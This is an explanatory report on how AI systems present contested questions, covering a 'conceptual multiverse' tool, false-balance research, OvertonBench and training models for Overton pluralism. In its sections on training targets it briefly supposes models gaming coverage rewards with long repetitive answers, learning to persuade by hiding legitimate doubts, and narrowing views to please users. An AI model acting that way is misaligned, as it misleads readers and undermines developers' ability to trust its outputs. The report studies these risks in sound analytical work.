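AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write each multiverse, check it and repair the parts that fail. They check whether a reasonable option is missing, whether two options amount to the same thing, whether an option contradicts an earlier choice, and whether a step relies on something the user hasn't agreed to. They also check whether each step has a clear result and whether the next question follows naturally. Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with one expert each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The checks then matched the expert's judgment in 91 per cent of new test cases. Other experts might have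 judged differently, since philosophers disagree about which questions are worth asking.

### What 15 students made of it

Ye and colleagues tested the system with 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students spent up to 20 minutes discussing a question with ChatGPT and then wrote a short essay. Afterwards, they explored the multiverse for up to 20 minutes and revised the essay.

All five students made changes. One reversed their answer on whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. The student who wrote about fearing death kept the same answer and was equally certain of it, but reorganised the essay around different readings of the question. Two others changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions at the end. A student who had found ChatGPT's answers shallow said the multiverse provided "a mental map" of how the arguments differ.

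Before using the multiverse, the students working on AI alignment ranked four possible answers to a controversial request and described the ideal one. Afterwards, two changed their ideal answer. Three became more confident and two became less confident, and one of those two said this was because they had greater clarity. Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something about poetry from the multiverse, and none said so about ChatGPT.

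Some students also showed signs of overload. One philosophy student called the multiverse overwhelming, although it gave them ideas that would make them more confident in their answer. Another worried about losing sight of the original question and letting the system's structure direct the inquiry. One poetry student felt "cluttered" by so many lines and preferred ChatGPT because it left more room for their own ideas.

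A study of this size can show that a reaction occurs, but not how common it is. Three of 15 participants had one of these complaints, which is compatible with a true share from about 4 to 48 per cent. The participants were also students at one university who volunteered to explore a philosophical question, so they may have more patience than most chatbot users.

The bigger problem is that every student used the ordinary tool first and the multiverse second, so they might have revised their essays just because they had another 20 minutes to think. The study also can't show that the structure helped, because nobody read the same answers as a plain list. In poetry, the benefit apparently came from seeing many complete, specific poems and had little to do with the decisions behind them. To isolate the effect of the structure, researchers would have to give one group the multiverse and another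 group the same answers in a list, with equal time for both.

### When equal treatment misleads

The conceptual multiverse organises answers without weighing them. That may suit a question about the fear of death, but it could mislead someone who asks about masks. Tags in its interface summarise the positions taken in the remaining answers, and users might treat these totals as evidence for a position. Suppose one branch contains three further decisions with two options each, and another contains only one such decision. The first leads to eight answers and the second to two, so 80 per cent of the answers come from the first branch, even if its starting assumption is weak.

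False balance most often comes up in criticism of journalism. SESP Magazine (2022), from Northwestern University, gives the example of a programme with one guest for masks and one against, which makes the medical community look evenly split. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* finds the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 announcement, when news reports treated the US President's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

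The obvious remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how the evidence or expert opinion divides. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether opposing comments still distort the impressions of people who have exact figures. In three experiments, people saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, and knew that these were the extremes.

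The excerpts made people slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. In the first two experiments, the average gap between the two kinds of film shrank by about a point or less, though the difference was statistically significant once Koehler adjusted for how each person used the scale. In the third, where people had to rate each excerpt and so could hardly skip it, the gap was 30.5 points with the excerpts and 35.1 without them.

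A fourth experiment, with 393 people, used material closer to a contested political question. Each participant saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of four statements.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
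| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read one comment from each side. Koehler asked everyone how likely two randomly chosen economists from the panel were to share the same opinion. For the carbon tax, the answer is about 87 per cent (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²), regardless of the comments. But on the first two statements, which had high consensus, people who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. One of the two dissenters on these statements had even written that the policy was probably a good one. On the last two statements, where economists were divided, the comments changed little.

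Koehler found no difference between showing the percentages before the comments and showing them after. The order of the comments affected only one measure. People were more likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy if the first comment supported the statement (3.25 against 2.87 out of 5). The study tested two kinds of order on several measures, so this single result needs replication.

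Koehler argues that the dilution effect is an unlikely explanation, because two typical reviews did not blur the difference between films as two extreme ones did. The evidence for this is thin, since the results with typical reviews fell between those with extreme reviews and those with none, and did not differ significantly from either. Other possible explanations are that seeing two sides makes people think in terms of an even split, or that any open conflict makes a subject feel uncertain.

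### Does stating the weight of evidence help?

Koehler's experiments show that exact figures on expert opinion don't completely protect people from false balance. The experiments can't show how much the figures help, because every participant received them. Other studies have compared people who were told how expert opinion was divided with people who weren't.

In three experiments on climate change by Imundo (2021), people who read contrarian views thought experts agreed less, even if they also read the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. Those who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the expert consensus. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports a weaker benefit, as such statements removed only some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims produced.

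*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes an experiment in which falsely balanced articles made people see less agreement among climate scientists. Telling readers about the consensus beforehand gave the most protection, and explaining in advance how false balance can mislead also worked. But the paper cites an earlier study in which misinformation cancelled out the benefit of consensus information. The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of misinformation.

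Consensus information can also help people who have not been shown a false balance. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read about the consensus estimated agreement among scientists at 89.8 per cent on average, compared with 83.9 per cent in the control group. They were also less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. The control group had only 43 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

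Giving the better-supported side more speakers doesn't seem to work as well as stating the evidence. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents of the scientific position, or five supporters and one opponent. The debate made people less favourable to vaccination, and there was no reliable evidence that the five-to-one panel reduced this effect, even in the experiment where everyone on the panel spoke. In the two experiments that tested viewers' memory of the panel, over 80 per cent remembered the number of opponents, so inattention is unlikely to be the reason.

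In those two experiments, some viewers read a short explanation of false balance before the debate. The debate then did less damage to their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it, even though the explanation didn't say whether the debate would be unbalanced. Answering the opponent's claims helped more than the explanation on every measure. These results don't contradict the climate studies, because Schmid and colleagues measured people's own attitudes, not their impression of what experts think. But they do suggest that an AI answer that mentions a weak claim should include a reply to it rather than rely on giving it less space.

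An answer about cloth masks could begin with the evidence that most cloth filters less well, then mention the dense fabrics that do better. This includes both views but presents the favourable one as an exception rather than a competing view.

### When a majority is not evidence

The share of experts who think masks work is evidence about whether they do, because the experts have looked at tests whose results depend on how cloth behaves. But counting experts is still a shortcut for examining the tests themselves. If ninety experts have all read the same flawed study, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as is agreement among five chatbots that learned from the same text.

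In the Brussels survey, 70 per cent of residents wanted more car-free days. This is good evidence of what people in Brussels want, which matters to a council that has to answer to them, but it isn't evidence that a quiet street is worth more than being able to park outside your home. Each person in the majority might gain a little from a closed street while a few people who can't walk far lose a great deal, and counting supporters doesn't measure the size of those gains and losses.

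An answer can therefore describe a minority view on car-free centres at the same length as the majority view without creating false balance, provided it doesn't imply that the public is evenly split. Adding "70 per cent support this" next to one view could pressure readers in the same way that several AI agents repeating one argument do. It seems better to report public support separately, in answer to how popular a policy is.

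Disputes about values still contain factual claims that an answer can weigh. For example, researchers can measure whether shops lose customers when a street closes to cars, regardless of how people feel about shopping.

### One dispute in three layouts

Suppose an answer on closing a city centre to cars contains four views. The simplest layout is a flat list:

1. Close it, because the streets would be quieter and safer for people on foot.
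2. Keep it open, because customers who drive would go elsewhere and shops would lose trade.
3. Keep it open, because people who can't walk far need a vehicle at the door.
4. Close it, because people on foot stay longer and shops would sell more.

A reader who counts the views on each side gets a tie of two against two, and may easily miss that the second and fourth views make opposite predictions about the same thing. Grouping the views by the value at stake puts these two together.

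| Value at stake | Views |
|---|---|
| Quiet and safety | Close it, because the streets would be quieter and safer for people on foot. |
| Local trade | Keep it open, because customers who drive would go elsewhere and shops would lose trade. Close it, because people on foot stay longer and shops would sell more. |
| Access | Keep it open, because people who can't walk far need a vehicle at the door. |

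This layout lets the reader see that the two views on trade share a goal but differ on how to achieve it. The evidence that grouping views by values helps readers explain a political dispute is indirect. Experiments have shown that informative headings make choosing a phone easier when the choice is unfamiliar, and some students in Ye and colleagues' study said that structure helped them see why answers differ.

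The third layout separates the factual disputes and adds the weight of evidence. The figures here are invented.

| Part of the dispute | Views involved | What the evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Would shops lose trade? | Shops would lose trade; shops would sell more | In eight of ten similar towns, sales stayed the same or rose. In two, they fell. |
| Would streets be quieter? | Streets would be quieter and safer | Noise fell in all ten towns. |
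| How much does quiet matter compared with access by car? | Streets would be quieter and safer; some people need a vehicle at the door | Nothing: this depends on what the reader values. |

These figures weaken the fear of losing trade but don't remove it, and the main remaining disagreement is between quiet and access. A reader might then notice that a ban with exemptions for disabled residents would address much of both concerns. A values-clarification exercise, like those in decision aids, would suit the last row but add little to the first two.

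Experiments also support part of this layout. Weight-of-evidence statements have corrected people's impressions of expert agreement on climate change, so a similar statement would probably help with the effect on shops. But none of these experiments tested whether separating facts from values stops readers from treating the whole question as a matter of opinion, or from expecting evidence to settle all of it.

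The third layout also contains more information than the other two, so a simple comparison would be unfair. A better experiment would include the evidence from the ten towns in all three layouts, then ask readers what the two sides disagree about and which parts of the dispute further studies could resolve.

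## What the evidence implies for pluralistic alignment objectives

A developer who wants an AI system to present disagreements well needs a training goal and a way to test whether the system meets it. Researchers on pluralistic alignment have proposed several goals. Most concern which views a model's answers contain, and few concern how those answers affect readers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

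*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or a community's values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of a given population would.

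*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, illustrates the difference between three pluralistic objectives with car-free streets. In its example, 50 per cent of residents want many more of them, 30 per cent want more with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep the current access for cars. An Overton-pluralistic answer describes all three positions. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, reasons from that priority. A distributional model argues for many more car-free streets in half of its answers and for keeping the current access in a fifth.

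Only Overton pluralism requires a model to show each reader several views. A distributional model can match a city's opinions perfectly while each resident sees just one of them. If 20 per cent of residents favour keeping current access, someone who asked the model the same question five times would still have a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing the case for it. Users of a steerable model can request several views one at a time, but they have to know which ones to request. The research on overload and opposing arguments therefore applies mainly to Overton pluralism.

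Sorensen and colleagues define it formally. For a question x, an answer y is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers:

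W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A response to a query x is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in W(x), the set of reasonable answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output M(x) equals W(x), so it can fail by leaving out a reasonable answer or by adding an unreasonable one.

The "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer is a problem for factual questions because a false belief could enter the window through popularity alone. This could happen if, for example, a quarter of the population believed that cloth masks filter better than surgical ones. Sorensen and colleagues let developers add restrictions, and they warn that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models were poor at this in 2024.

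One argument for Overton-pluralistic advice is that considering several judgments encourages people to deliberate instead of going with their first reaction. The evidence for this prediction is mixed.

Chatbots had already moved toward combining perspectives in one answer before anyone trained them specifically to do so. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied why models give less varied answers after alignment training. They found that the trained models tend to write longer answers, each combining information that the original model would have spread over several answers.

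### Do people feel represented?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the definition into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight language models and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

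An algorithm defines the perspectives by grouping people who voted alike, and it picks the number of groups that separates them most clearly. A model's answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4. The model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over all questions. A second version weights each group by its size.

Participants fell into six groups on a question about gun control. The largest, about 61 per cent of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Another, about 5 per cent, accepted some regulation but also affirmed the constitutional right to bear arms. An answer that covered only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the first version and about 0.66 on the weighted one.

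This method lets participants decide which views belong together, instead of leaving that to researchers or another AI system. But it may detect people's positions better than their reasons. Two people who want a car ban, one to reduce noise and one to reduce air pollution, might vote alike on most statements and end up in the same group.

The table shows the average scores of the eight models and two reference points that Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated.

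| | Share of views covered | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Answer that covers only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Views covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The average model covered more than one view but far from all of them. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this is because ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Another possible reason is that people don't feel represented by an answer that is mostly about views they reject.

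Models that covered more views also tended to seem more politically slanted to people in an earlier study of the same models, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This would be an awkward trade-off for developers, but a correlation of that size among only seven models could easily be due to chance.

Participants in this study already had a view and were looking for it in the answers. Their ratings can show whether a supporter of gun rights recognises her own position in an answer, but not whether someone who wants stricter laws understands that position better after reading it.

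Because collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for the 15 most political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and predicted scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first on the predictions and seventh on the human ratings. A developer who used such predictions to train a model could improve its predicted ratings more than its human ratings.

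### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives without being prompted to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this study, the program gave up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for following a set format.

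To score coverage, the program counted how many perspectives in an answer matched a reference list of at least five, using each item on the list only once. These lists come from a dataset in which a language model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them, although Fu and colleagues describe them as human perspectives. An answer would earn no points for a view that the language model did not include.

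The training achieved its own goal. On a test of how well answers matched the reference lists, a trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives. The trained model's answers averaged 327 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 897 for one of the larger models.

When Fu and colleagues removed the points for avoiding repetition, answers kept growing during training, because longer answers picked up more matches. With those points included, the length levelled off. Scoring only for coverage can therefore push a model towards the long, repetitive answers most likely to tire readers.

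Even with these points, the scoring doesn't penalise a distinct perspective that nobody holds. One sample answer, about playing video games at work when there is no work to do, presents ten perspectives: happiness, productivity, personal growth, work-life balance, autonomy, responsibility, the right to leisure, the right to privacy, the duty of self-care and the duty to contribute to society. Several make nearly the same point, and the answer doesn't show which matter most. Someone who wanted to know whether it was all right to play might still not know after reading it.

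Fu and colleagues also tested their models on the OvertonBench questions, with another language model as the judge. In the original version, the judge estimates whether a particular person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. Fu and colleagues instead asked the judge whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches that person's view. They argue that the original question often favours answers that take a single side.

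The new question fits the definition of Overton pluralism better, since an answer can include a view without sounding as if someone who holds it wrote it. But it measures something different, so the scores of 0.428 for the best of the trained models and 0.441 for GPT-5.4 don't show that either beats the models that people rated between 0.35 and 0.41.

### Views that nobody holds

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a coverage score needs a second score beside it, which they call validity. If H is the set of views that people hold and M is the set of views in the answer, the two scores are:

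Coverage = number of views in both H and M ÷ number of views in H

Validity = number of views in both H and M ÷ number of views in M

Validity has the same formula as precision, a standard measure for search engines. An answer can cover every view by including enough invented ones, just as a search engine can find every relevant page by returning the whole internet.

Suppose a population is split among five views on a question, with shares of 45, 30, 15, 6 and 4 per cent. Three possible answers would score as follows.

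| Answer | Views covered | People whose view appears | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three most common views | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| All five views | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All five, and five that nobody holds | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last two answers are equally good if judged only by coverage. But if each answer were 600 words long and gave every view equal space, the third would have 300 words on positions no one supports and only 60 on each real view. The first would have 200 words on each of its three real views.

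Whether to add the two smallest views depends on what they are. On the car ban, the 4 per cent might be residents who can't leave home without a vehicle and might lose more than anyone else. On masks, the 4 per cent might believe something that laboratory tests have refuted. The coverage and precision scores are identical in both cases. They would also stay the same if the answer put the views in a confusing order or left out the evidence, so neither score can show whether anyone reasoned better after reading.

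Real models have trouble with both scores. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. When the models were given only the question, just 3.4 per cent of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3 per cent of the human ones. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility.

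Kim and colleagues then told the models to make their essays as different from each other as possible. Each model now recovered 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. But only 47.6 to 60.3 per cent of the models' arguments matched one that a person had made, compared with 77 per cent without the instruction. One unmatched argument about cleanliness was that sterility isolates people from authentic human connection. In longer essays from the Boston Review, only 27.6 per cent of the models' arguments had a human match.

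These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because each New York Times debate had only about five human essays, and an argument missing from those essays may still have plenty of supporters. The small sample does less to explain the models' low coverage. Even with the essays of all five models combined, about a third of the arguments that only one person had made were missing.

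Models can also reproduce a position without the reasons people give for it. Among essays with the same main argument, 41 per cent of the supporting points in human essays were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent in ordinary AI essays. People tended to cite specific cases or remedies, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes with a physical barrier, while models wrote about abstract concepts. A benchmark that only checks whether a position appears would miss this loss, even though readers need the reasons to weigh the position.

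A study of creative tasks points to the same tension between coverage and precision. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) asked small open models for unusual uses of everyday objects and raised the temperature, which makes output more random. The share of human ideas that the models came close to rose from 21 to 50 per cent on average, while the share of the models' ideas within the human range fell from 97 to 92 per cent. The extra variety reduced precision only slightly in this case, but the models still came close to far fewer human ideas than a second sample of people did (89 per cent).

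### Better targets for training and testing

Any recommendation to developers is an inference, because most of the relevant experiments involved shoppers, patients, voters or people checking facts, and few used AI answers to contested questions.

Measuring what people know or can do after reading an answer would probably be the most useful change. Developers could vary the number of views in answers of equal length and compare how well readers do on each type of question. If doubling the number of views left readers no better off, the extra views would be hard to justify by their benefit to readers.

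OvertonBench already has most of what such a test requires for disputes about values. After reading an answer, a supporter of the ban could write the best case against it, and people in the opposing groups could rate how well that case represents them. The ratings would measure how well readers understand each other, in addition to how well each group recognises itself.

There are good arguments against training models on reader outcomes. Measuring these outcomes is slow, expensive and easy to get wrong, since someone has to decide what readers ought to know. A model rewarded whenever readers ended up with the correct belief might learn to persuade them by hiding legitimate doubts. Tests given straight after reading can also miss later changes. In the experiment with chatbots that posed as party supporters, almost all the effects had gone after four weeks. It therefore seems safer to use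 reader outcomes mainly for testing finished systems, and to keep accuracy, coverage and precision as training requirements.

The number of views a model presents should also depend on the question. When the model is usually right about a factual matter, giving its own answer and then the best objection will probably serve readers better than a balanced debate. A single adviser who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time did better than two opposing ones. For a personal decision, the reader needs every realistic option and some help working out what matters to them. Broad coverage makes most sense for disputes about values.

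Sorensen and colleagues' definitions allow for this, because they separate correct answers from reasonable ones. But a model still has to decide which kind of question it faces. If it mistakes a dispute about values for a factual question, it will present one side's values as the truth, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will present a settled fact as a matter of opinion. Many questions contain both kinds of dispute, so a model should usually classify each part separately.

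Developers could also reward structure. Fu and colleagues' scoring gives format points for using the right tags and sentence pattern and avoiding near-duplicate lines. A better version would give points for grouping views that disagree about the same thing and for separating factual claims from values. But a model could easily learn to earn these points with headings that don't help readers. Headings as empty as "Category A" made coffee drinkers more satisfied without helping them choose, so a judge would have to check that each heading is informative.

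Choosing weights requires similar care. The weighted OvertonBench score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which suits a description of public opinion but not a factual claim. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two doubles its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

Finally, developers shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings alone. People were less satisfied with a chatbot that put accuracy first, and with chatbots that disagreed with them on behalf of their own party. Automatic judges may have a similar bias. Kim and colleagues tested six, including two reward models, which are programs trained on human preferences to score a model's answers. All six preferred essays with common arguments to essays with rare ones, though one judge's preference was not significant for human essays. Training models on such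 judges' scores could remove the arguments that are already hardest to find.

A model that caters to its users may give a narrower range of views to the people who would gain most from a wider one. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada et al., 2026) found that models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions once the user had revealed a belief. Benchmarks that use neutral questions would not detect this, so developers should test the same question with and without a stated opinion.

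### Why coverage may matter anyway

One objection is that representation is valuable even if it doesn't help the reader. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many modern societies see accepting competing values as valuable in itself, and they cite political theorists from Tocqueville to Rawls. On this view, a resident who needs a car at the door has a complaint if an AI system used by half the city never mentions people like her, whether or not mentioning them would help other readers reason better.

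This is a good reason not to judge an answer by its readers alone, but it doesn't mean every answer must include every view. A council can treat residents fairly without hearing from all of them on every item, as long as they get a hearing when a decision affects them. An AI system might meet a similar standard by including the views of those with most at stake and offering the others on request. Including a view is also not enough to treat the person who holds it fairly. If the system reduces the resident's case to a vague sentence about accessibility, she may reasonably feel misrepresented.

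Another objection concerns the power of AI companies over which views people encounter. If hundreds of millions of people take their questions to a few AI systems, the views those systems leave out may gradually stop occurring to anyone. Omitting a view denies readers the chance to judge it, and those who have never heard of it won't notice that it's missing. Measuring reader outcomes offers little protection, because a company that overlooked a perspective when training the model would probably overlook it again when writing the test, and readers could then score full marks without knowing that perspective.

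The coverage results make this worry more serious. Someone who read the answers of all eight models in OvertonBench would still miss about 31 per cent of the views, so switching between systems is only a partial remedy. This seems to be the best argument for checking coverage separately, against a list of views that comes from people rather than a model. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each view and who judged it reasonable, and deliberately looking for perspectives that models tend to omit. However, testing which views a model can produce doesn't require it to present them all in one answer.

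The remaining objection is that giving every reader the same three well-chosen views may help each of them reason well but still narrow public debate to those three. The experiment with two writing assistants hinted at this difference between individual and population effects, since any benefit of the second assistant was in the variety of essays across writers, not in the quality of each essay.

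Developers could reduce this problem without making answers longer. In the example with five views, suppose the system always includes the two most common ones and picks the third at random from the other three. Among a million readers, about 333,000 would see each of those three, whereas always showing the top three would hide two views from everyone. However, two-thirds of readers would no longer see the view held by 15 per cent. Random selection would be a bad choice for a medical decision, where omitting one option could harm the patient. It is easier to defend for a general question about city traffic, particularly if the answer mentions that other views exist.

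### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, including when to present several views. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, along with a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between them.

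Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, including that the model should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are user-level rules, so users can override them, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the spec also forbids the model to steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives. On climate policy, for example, the model should give both economic and environmental arguments.

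In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, to give balanced information on political questions, and generally to keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks. But Anthropic also warns against false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that a model that talks to so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views.

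Under either policy, a model would probably answer a question about a car-free centre with several views and no verdict of its own. OpenAI's rule against selective omission applies wherever important perspectives could be left out, while Anthropic's request for several perspectives applies only where consensus is lacking. Anthropic's condition fits the evidence on factual questions somewhat better because it gives the model a reason to answer the mask question directly, but it also requires the model to judge correctly whether a consensus exists. OpenAI's rule protects more directly against silently omitting a view, but someone still has to decide which perspectives are important enough to include.

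Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies how many views an answer should contain or how to arrange them, and it would be hard to set one number for every question. They could more practically commit to testing their policies on readers. OpenAI could check whether people who read the economic and environmental arguments on climate policy can explain both, and Anthropic could check whether readers of Claude's answers can tell a settled question from an open one.
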